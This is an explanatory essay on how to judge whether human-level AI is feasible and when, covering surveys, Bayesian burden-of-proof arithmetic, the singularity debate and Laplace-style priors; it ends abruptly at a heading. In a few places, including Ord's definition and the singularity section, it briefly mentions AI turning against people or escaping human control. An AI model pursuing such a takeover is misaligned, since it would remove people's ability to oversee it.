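# Judging whether human-level AI is feasible, and how soon, when nobody knows how to build it

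## What it means to call an unbuilt machine feasible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Several companies say they aim to build it, and researchers, investors and forecasting sites regularly publish the year in which they expect it, though nobody has yet shown how to build it.

An engineer estimating the cost of a bridge measures the span, looks up the strength of steel, prices the steel and labour, and adds a margin for bad ground. The estimate may be badly wrong, but the engineer can name every step needed to build the bridge, and other people have taken those steps before. A forecaster of AGI has no such list of steps. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, puts 80% of his probability on a range from 3 to 100 years from now. That would be too wide for a bridge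 estimate, but Ord thinks everyone's range for advanced AI should look roughly like his.

The engineer has a recipe, which the forecaster lacks. A recipe is a known procedure that would produce the intended system if somebody followed it with stated resources. Even a slow or ruinously expensive procedure counts, because somebody can at least calculate what it would cost.

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The idea comes from the writer Holden Karnofsky. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that such a system need not be general, since one that was brilliant at scientific research and poor at most other jobs could qualify. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated kind of AI first exists. People usually quote a single year from it, which hides how widely the dates are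 spread. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose distribution in early 2026 peaked in 2028, had its median in 2030, and still left at least one chance in ten for dates after 2050.

### How the definition moves the date

In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"). The combined forecasts put a 50% chance on the first by 2047 and on the second by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close together, since an occupation is more or less a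 bundle of tasks.

The way a question is asked can apparently move a headline date by decades without anybody changing their mind about AI. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations first asked them about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. The form of the question also had a large effect. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put the even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away.

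Forecasts from 2026 are scattered too. The table lists Ord's own, two from the public forecasting site Metaculus, and one from an expert panel polled in April and May, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The first "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 |
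| Metaculus | The first "general" AI system | November 2030 |
| Ord, for Forethought | AI that could take over the world if its goals turned against people, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute | A commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

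The last row needs careful reading. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the year 2050 applies only if that happens. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 gives about a 40% chance by 2050, which is a rougher and less exciting figure than "experts expect AGI in 2050". (It is rough because it multiplies the medians of a group as if they were one person's beliefs.)

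Company leaders also disagree about what counts as AGI. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the firm's new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualified. "I think we're there," he said (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Seven weeks later Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, predicted AGI for 2028 or 2029 (24matins, *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028*, 2026). Hassabis uses a much harder test, which is whether an AI given only the science that existed before 1901 could derive, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity (程, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 2026). He and Brockman could therefore agree about every result Astra has produced and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

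Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and the technology writer M. G. Siegler, who quotes him in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), concludes that it has become a marketing term. Ord has a better response than giving up on the word. Hikers who see a mountain rising into a cloud can sensibly plan for poor visibility, even though nobody will be able to name the step at which they entered the cloud. Similarly, the vagueness of "AGI" does little harm while AGI is far off, but a great deal once it is close. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether AI has reached the edge of the cloud, so forecasters now have to say exactly what would count as AGI.

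### Five claims inside the word "feasible"

Even with AGI pinned down, a person who calls it feasible may be claiming any of five things. They run from weakest to strongest.

1. Physics allows it. A spacecraft moving at half the speed of light would break no law of nature, whereas a perpetual-motion machine would.
2. It is computable, meaning that some program could do it, given unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop.
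3. It is computable with affordable resources. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible game is easy to write, and no computer could finish running it.
4. Human researchers can find the method. The key to a well-encrypted file is short and costs nothing to use, yet a thief without it could guess until the stars burn out.
5. They will probably find it by a given date. In 1960 a rocket engineer could be sure that a crewed Moon landing was achievable and quite unsure that anyone would manage it before 1970.

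If these are read as claims about a machine that somebody could really run, each one presupposes those above it, so it can't be more probable than any of them. Evidence for one claim does not by itself establish the claims below it. The human brain shows that physics permits human-level intelligence, but not that anyone will work out how to reproduce it by 2040. Doubts about a claim also need not apply to the ones above it. For example, AGI could be computable even if it is unlikely by 2030. People often argue badly about AI by defending a date with a point about physics, or by denying that something is possible at all because this year's chatbot made a silly mistake.

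Grace and colleagues avoided some of this by defining the word for respondents. An individual task counted as "feasible" if a laboratory with resources to match the best could get an AI to do it within a year. That definition covers the first four claims at once, since a lab that could do this within a year must already have the method or be very near it. Respondents had to supply the date and ignore whether any lab would choose to do the work. This is sensible for a survey, but it means that a feasibility date can pass without anyone building the machine, for instance because governments have halted the work, whereas a timeline in the strict sense concerns when the machine exists.

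### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

Claims like these need some arithmetic for changing one's mind. The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before counting the evidence at hand. Odds express the same thing as a ratio, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule joins them:

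new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% probability to the claim that today's methods will produce AGI by 2035, which is odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Then a new model passes a hard test of learning from experience over several weeks. The forecaster thinks a pass by now had a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The new odds are 0.25 × 3, or 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

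If the model had failed, the ratio would have been 0.40 / 0.80, or one half, and the forecaster's probability would have dropped to about 11%. If a pass would count as evidence for a claim, a failure has to count as evidence against it.

The final probability depends heavily on the starting one. A sceptic who began at 1% and agreed with the forecaster about the test would end at about 3%. Two likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if the second piece of evidence is new. If a second test is so similar to the first that any model passing one would pass the other, its likelihood ratio, given the first result, is about 1, and the forecaster should keep the same estimate. Twenty impressive benchmark scores may amount to two or three pieces of evidence.

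### Whether the recipe is still unknown

For most of the history of AI, the recipe for AGI was clearly missing, but as of December 2026 people disagree about whether it still is. The present method is to train large neural networks on human data and then by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If carrying this method further produces AGI, then the recipe already exists, and forecasting becomes much more like costing the bridge, a matter of chips, electricity, money and time.

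Some forecasters work as though the present method is enough. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues extend recent trends and expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They do not say outright that the present method is enough, and their forecast does not strictly require it, because an automated researcher could look for whatever was still missing.

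Their biggest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. From this they calculated that AI was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. That is a reason to take the news seriously and to treat the model's next output as tentative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also supports the present method, observing that the four things he had named as driving progress (training on data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and the software that turns them into agents) have all kept working so far.

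Others think pieces are missing. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build systems that model the physical world, argued in an interview that training on text alone will never reach human level. 杨 (2026) reports his arithmetic in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, which come to about 100 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that text is a small part of what a mind learns from. His argument applies only to training on text alone, which is a narrower method than the one the laboratories now use.

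Other researchers share LeCun's doubt that scaling is enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* counts OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among them, but concedes that there is little hard evidence that making models bigger will stop improving them. People who think something is missing can still expect AGI soon. According to 24matins, Hassabis expects it in two or three years, even though his company still has several technical limits to overcome.

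A third group holds that the question is out of date because AGI in a weaker sense is already here. Brockman took this position in September, and four academics had taken it in February. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that much of the case rests on benchmarks, which measure particular abilities under controlled conditions and so do not measure the generality that the term AGI was coined to describe.

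In an early 2026 essay on whether AGI had arrived, Todd agreed with the objectors that it had not. The systems of the time were superhuman at some things and worse than almost anyone at others, such as hiring a contractor and managing a bathroom renovation to completion. They also trailed human experts at novel research, though AI's mathematical results later that year narrowed this gap considerably. By the definition at the top of this section, a system that can prove theorems but cannot manage the renovation is not yet AGI, even if its makers say it is.

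## Who has to prove what

People who hear that AGI may arrive within ten years often reply that such a big claim needs very good evidence. They are assigning a burden of proof, meaning the amount of evidence a claim needs before anyone should believe it. A claim with a lower prior probability needs more evidence, so arguments about who has to prove what are mostly arguments about priors, even when nobody mentions a number.

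### What "too wild" means

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky says he thinks that people who find a forecast too wild, but can't point to a particular flaw in it, usually have in mind some simple view on which it looks very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, a listener thinks of the huge number of startups that never became anything like Google. This ignores everything particular about her company, but it gives the listener a prior, and the listener can fairly ask what makes her different from all the other founders who said the same.

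Karnofsky had wild forecasts of his own to defend. He put the chance of AI that could automate essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it came, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever took over could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy, lasting billions of years. Two-thirds times a half times a half is a sixth, which is near the low end of the 15–30% chance he gave to this century mattering more than any other.

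The obvious objection to calling this century the most important is that there are so many centuries. Humans have existed for roughly between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, and only one can be the most important. If the future lasts billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and the prior probability that ours is the most important falls below 1 in 10 million.

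Karnofsky replies that anyone with billions of years ahead of them lives very near the beginning, where a decisive century is more plausible. If people will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 100,000 years, any given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the century of the launch. He admits that this still leaves a burden of proof, and adds reasons to think that the present is unusual. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and it can't keep growing at today's rate for more than about another 80 centuries. If a reader concluded that the launch must come while the growth lasts, their starting estimate would be roughly 1 in 80.

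The table gives the likelihood ratio needed to move a person from each prior to the low end of Karnofsky's range. The last row is about a different claim, transformative AI by 2036. It starts from an 8% estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson, who considered only how long and how hard people have tried to build AGI.

| Simple view | Prior | Forecast to reach | Likelihood ratio required |
|---|---|---|---|
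| Every century counts alike, over billions of years | 1 in 10 million | 15% | about 1.8 million |
| Every century counts alike, over the longest human past and an equal future | 1 in 100,000 | 15% | about 18,000 |
| The launch comes within 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | about 180 |
| The launch comes while economic growth lasts | 1 in 80 | 15% | about 14 |
| People have been trying to build AGI for a few decades | 8% | 10% | about 1.3 |

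In the third row, prior odds of 1/999 have to become odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and 0.176 × 999 is about 176. In the last row, 0.08/0.92 is 0.087 and 0.10/0.90 is 0.111, so the ratio is 1.28. An AI passing the invented test of learning from experience, described earlier, had a likelihood ratio of 3. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to 15% would take about five separate results as strong as that, while getting from 8% to 10% would take one fairly weak hint. (Karnofsky's later dates ask for more, a ratio of 7 or 8 from Davidson's matching figures, but that is still nowhere near 180.)

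The burden of proof in this table varies by a factor of more than a million, almost entirely because of the choice of prior. The heavy burdens apply to the claim that a particular century is the most important one, and AGI could arrive without making that claim true. For example, it might arrive in 2036 and leave humans in charge. Somebody who doubts AGI by 2036 because most centuries can't be the most important one is applying the burden of proof for a different claim.

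Another simple view comes from economics. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over 200 years, and the AI Karnofsky describes might make it grow by 100% a year or more. If that were coming, growth should already be speeding up, but it was stagnating in the richest countries when he wrote. Karnofsky finds this argument reasonable, and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier. But he replies that 200 years is a short window. Over all of economic history growth has mostly accelerated, and a model that extends the acceleration gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. This only partly removes the burden of proof. Researchers still dispute whether the record shows one long acceleration or several separate eras that each grew faster than the last, and the model doesn't fit a jump as sudden as the Industrial Revolution. Economic history seems to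 supply two priors, depending on how far back a person looks, and neither is strong enough to settle the matter.

He answers the complaint that people have always overhyped AI by arguing that most extravagant forecasts of human-level AI date from 1956 to 1973, so there have been fewer false alarms than people think.

Karnofsky thinks most of these objections are too general. He argues that some people may really live in the most important century, and that a habit of thought that would reliably stop them from noticing is dangerous. I think he is partly right. Assuming that one's own century is ordinary would serve people well in nearly every century, which makes it a good prior. It becomes a mistake when someone holds it so firmly that no evidence could overcome it.

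### Possible, impossible, and by when

One working method is enough to show that something can be done, but showing that it can't be done requires ruling out every method, including the ones nobody has thought of. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium. Three years later he proved himself wrong by overseeing one in a pile of uranium bricks, as Yudkowsky (2017) recalls in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

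Failed attempts don't prove that something is impossible, because each one rules out only the method tried. A general law can rule out every method at once, as the conservation of energy does for perpetual-motion machines. Without such a law, "impossible" usually means that nobody knows how to do it. The physicist David Deutsch, whom *Wizards and prophets of AI* quotes, holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, given the right knowledge. That leaves open whether anyone will get the knowledge, and when. No number of failures could refute the claim that human-level AI is possible, so the claim gains little support from having survived seventy years of them.

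The sceptic has the advantage in arguments about dates. AGI will exist by the end of 2030 only if people could find a method within four years, somebody does find it, there are enough chips and electricity, and no war, crash or government ban stops the work. If each of these conditions had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 41%. The sceptic is right if any one of them fails. A detailed story about how AGI will arrive is less probable than a vague one for the same reason, since every added detail also has to come true.

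The sceptic's advantage shrinks as the forecast date gets later. If AGI had a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, "not by the end of 2030" would have a 92% chance of being right, but "not by the end of 2100" would have only a 22% chance, because attempts along every route would have to fail for 74 years. Even for near dates, multiplying the probabilities of the steps on one route can mislead, because it leaves out other routes that might work.

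Confident claims that AGI is far off therefore need evidence too. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that to know AGI is decades away, a person would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to get, and that people rarely know this until the puzzle is nearly finished. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best recent result on those was 50 to 60%, and a few months later a new method reached about 70%.

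The story shows that the panel found a two-year forecast harder than a much longer one, which is suspicious. It doesn't show that they were wrong about AGI, since the second prediction had not yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote. Optimists should have to answer the reverse question and name the most impressive thing they are very confident somebody will do within two years.

### The strongest case for a heavy burden

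The singularity hypothesis holds that AI systems will learn to improve themselves, that their intelligence will grow faster and faster for a sustained period, and that they will end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system's intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, reaches a thousand times its starting level by month 17.9, and becomes infinite at month 18. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary, meaning that they have a low prior probability, and says that their advocates owe us many excellent reasons to believe them.

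Growth of this kind seldom lasts. A famous 1960 model of world population fitted the past well and predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and demographers expect the population to level off. Thorstad gives several reasons to think that AI would slow down too:

- Good ideas get harder to find. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to under one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.
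- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time without limit and can't touch the rest, it runs at most ten times faster.
- Matter and energy run short. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

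In a working-paper version, Thorstad (2022) also examines where the explosive growth in Bostrom's argument comes from. Bostrom takes the rate of improvement to be the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence *I* while difficulty falls as 1/*I*, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I* squared, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. If difficulty stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom supports the falling difficulty by supposing that computers have doubled in capacity every 18 months with constant effort, but the eighteenfold drop in productivity shows that effort was far from constant.

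This is a good argument against Bostrom's model. It doesn't follow that harder ideas must prevent an explosion, because AI could also supply more researchers. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the condition exact. It implies

growth rate of AI technology = δ × *R*^λ / *A*^β

where *A* is the level of the technology, *R* is research effort, δ is a constant, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. In the simplest case AI does the research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate keeps rising if λ is greater than β. Put another way, the combined returns to research, here λ/β, have to exceed 1.

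If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5 (both invented values), each doubling of the technology requires about 1.4 times as much research as the one before. But by then the number of researchers has also doubled, and even after duplication they do about 1.7 times as much research, so progress accelerates. If β is 1 instead, each doubling requires twice as much research and progress slows down. Progress could therefore speed up or slow down as ideas get harder to find, and somebody has to measure the returns to find out which. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks still applies, since research effort won't keep pace with the technology if experiments have to wait for chips.

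Other critics dispute how low the prior should be. One reader of *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that accelerating growth is among the more robust patterns in world history, so expecting it to continue is hardly extraordinary. Another asked why the explosion had to last so long, given that people would lose control of events soon after machines became smarter than them. This matters because much of the burden Thorstad places on proponents comes from the word "sustained". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that a literal singularity, in which the technology becomes infinite, requires growth to compound infinitely many times within a finite period. A few years of unusually fast improvement would not require that, and could still be alarming.

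Thorstad has made a strong case that the claim that AI will improve itself across many orders of magnitude needs a lot of evidence. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated in November 2026 is little evidence for it, because it is only one point on the curve. Thorstad makes the same objection to an earlier argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. But he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, so anyone who quotes him against AGI by 2035 is applying his demand for evidence to a claim he set aside.

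### When the probability is a guess

A more radical objection is that some of these probabilities are too unreliable to use at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case against forecasts of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does, or from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for AI extinction, which leaves only personal judgement, and that varies enormously. In a months-long tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 12% or more, while half of the experienced general forecasters gave it 0.38% or less.

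A good track record wouldn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another is identical except that she never says less than 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. A person could therefore exaggerate rare disasters for a lifetime, and nobody could tell from the scores.

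This argument is strong when applied to forecasts of extinction, but weaker for timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think AI milestones are easier to forecast, as long as the milestones are meaningful. They accepted a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of machines matching humans by 2040, but pointed out that the question defined "match" by exam results.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people make claims about the future anyway, and that a number is clearer than a word like "negligible". She works for Metaculus, and her example is its question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The site's forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were printing confident articles in both directions. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of numbers helping with an event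 that had no obvious reference class, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 within weeks, as they could with this one.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers are worthless, it doesn't follow that there is little to worry about. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) gives the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to the argument that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. (MR is *Marginal Revolution*, the blog of the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Alexander is answering.) If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people wouldn't know what to expect, and they wouldn't find that reassuring.

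Alexander considers three ways to rescue the argument and finds problems with each. The first is to say that the base rate for human extinction is very low. But the rate depends on the comparison. One person could point out that no major invention has yet killed everyone, which suggests about 0%, and another that each more intelligent human species wiped out its predecessor, which suggests about 100%. Being uncertain gives no reason to prefer either. The second is to treat extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so give it a 1% chance. But then a person could lower the danger just by thinking of more outcomes, such as the aliens in his example being missionaries, scientists or uranium buyers. The third is to assume that whatever nobody has proved is false. This can mislead when nobody has looked for evidence, as when people said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no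 evidence the virus spread between humans.

Alexander is right about all of this, and it applies to dates too. Doubt about a forecast of AGI by 2030 is a reason to spread probability more widely, not to move it all to 2080. But he also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance, and this can't be a general rule. "AGI will first arrive in the 2030s", "in the 2040s" and "in the 2050s" can't each have a 50% chance. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a prior, so people who are worried about AGI and people who aren't both have to argue for the prior they use.

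### Acting before anyone is sure

The burden for believing a claim is different from the burden for acting on it. Suppose a precaution costs *C* whatever happens, and prevents a loss of *L* if AGI arrives by a certain date. On average it pays for itself when the probability *p* of AGI by that date satisfies

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if AGI arrives, it is worth buying at any probability of AGI above 2%. A forecaster at 8% and another at 43% should both buy it. If it costs $10 million, the threshold is 20%, and their disagreement matters because only the second should buy it. People buy home insurance on the same basis, though hardly any of them believe their house will burn down.

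The formula becomes dangerous when the loss, *L*, is enormous. If extinction counts as a nearly infinite loss, almost any probability justifies almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile. They also think governments must give the public a justification before restricting its freedom, so those who want restrictions have to defend their estimates. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

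This argument is sensible but incomplete. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay when the newsletter was called AI Snake Oil, asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk turns out to be high. He also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast. Leaving AI alone is also a policy, and its possible harms should be counted. Some of this disagreement may matter less in practice. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), written jointly with people who expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, sets out what the two sides agreed on.

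Yudkowsky's essay is mainly an argument that people waiting for a clear sign that AGI is coming will not get one. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people in a group hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else knows, so nobody feels embarrassed to leave. He expects warning signs of AGI but no equivalent of the alarm, because people will be able to dismiss every impressive result by saying the task was easier than they had thought, as they did with chess.

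A reader's comment on the essay makes a related point about rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If progress depends on discoveries that arrive this way, the final year before human-level AI will look much like earlier years.

Katja Grace (2021), who led the researcher survey described earlier, doubts that alarms work like this even for fires. In a televised rerun of the experiment, a group of people stayed in the smoke while an alarm rang. She thinks that fear of embarrassment slows people down but doesn't paralyse them, and that societies usually respond to danger through accumulating evidence, argument and a few people willing to look silly early. Events since then give some support to both views. When Brockman announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, many people who could see the same model disagreed,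 so there has been no alarm. But heads of major companies now routinely predict AGI within a few years, and such predictions became respectable gradually, as Grace would expect.

Yudkowsky offers a useful test for people who feel too uncertain to act. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years can imagine that everyone else thinks so too and agrees on the right precaution for those odds. If taking the precaution would then feel easy, the person was hesitating because of what others would think, and more evidence about AI is unlikely to change that.

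## Starting from base rates

A base rate is how often something happens among cases of a given kind. It can supply a prior to somebody who has no idea how the thing works. Car insurers rely on base rates, but AGI looks like a poor subject for one, because people have tried to build it for about seventy years without success, which makes the base rate zero. That doesn't show AGI is impossible, since every invention had a base rate of zero before somebody made it.

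Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) uses the record in a better way, and is the source of the 8% that Karnofsky's argument started from. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth founded the field of AI, and who has learned only three things each year since: how many people were working on AI, how much computation they used, and whether anyone had built AGI. The probability this person should give to AGI is a starting point, which should then be adjusted for evidence about actual AI systems, such as benchmark results.

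### The sunrise problem

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident somebody should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the *N* days so far. Using the share of past days with a sunrise as the probability would give 100%, which is far too confident after three days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance of rising every day, that nobody knows this chance, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) for tomorrow, which is 4/5 after three sunrises. This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

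The same rule applies to failures. By the end of 2020, people had tried for 64 years to build AGI without succeeding, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of failure in all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving 65/81, or about 80%. Laplace's rule gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

Davidson thinks this is much too high. Someone using Laplace's rule at Dartmouth would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds in its first year. Because the estimate starts far too high, it is still too high after 64 failures.

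The rule also gives different probabilities depending on the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice that shouldn't affect the forecast. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials, and 99% with one-month trials.

### Four inputs and a formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace had fixed.

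- **First-trial probability:** the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- **Virtual successes:** the number of imaginary successes the forecaster counts before the real trials begin. Fewer of them make each failure lower the estimate faster. Laplace's value is 1.
- **Start date:** the time from which failures begin to count.
- **Definition of a trial:** a calendar year, or some amount of research or computation.

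Write the first-trial probability as 1/*k*. With one virtual success, the probability that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is

1/(*k* + *n*)

and the probability that *m* more trials all fail is

(*k* + *n* − 1)/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson's central value for *k* is 300. This is the same as using Laplace's rule as if people had already failed for 298 years when the Dartmouth conference met. It also implies a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years.

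At the end of 2020, *n* was 64 and sixteen years remained until the end of 2036, so the chance of no AGI was 363/379 and the chance of AGI was 4.2%. At the end of 2026, *n* is 70 and ten years remain, so the chance of no AGI is 369/379 and the chance of AGI is 2.6%. Most of the drop comes from having fewer years left. Six more years without AGI only lowered the chance of AGI in the next year from 1/364 to 1/370.

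| First-trial probability | AGI in the first 100 years of trying | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Seventy years of failed research don't show that AGI is very unlikely soon, though people often argue that they do. As the table shows, even somebody who began with Laplace's very optimistic starting assumption would still give AGI a 12% chance by 2036. To get below 1%, a person must have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. That might be a sensible opinion, but the failures since then don't support it much, because a person with almost any modest expectation would have predicted them too.

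The other inputs matter less. With *v* virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*k* + *n*/*v*). If someone starts at 1/100 and sees fifty failures, their estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson thinks that 1/600 is an overreaction to fifty unsurprising failures and that 1/105 is hardly a reaction, so he prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. At *k* = 300, changing *v* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%.

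The start date matters less when years with more technological progress count for more. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and each year since then counts as one trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age brought far less new technology than a year in the twentieth century, so Davidson weights each year by the growth of French income per head. He chose France because it has good records and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as only 139 trials, and the chance rises to 3.1%. Starting in 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, gives 4.8%.

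### Counting effort instead of years

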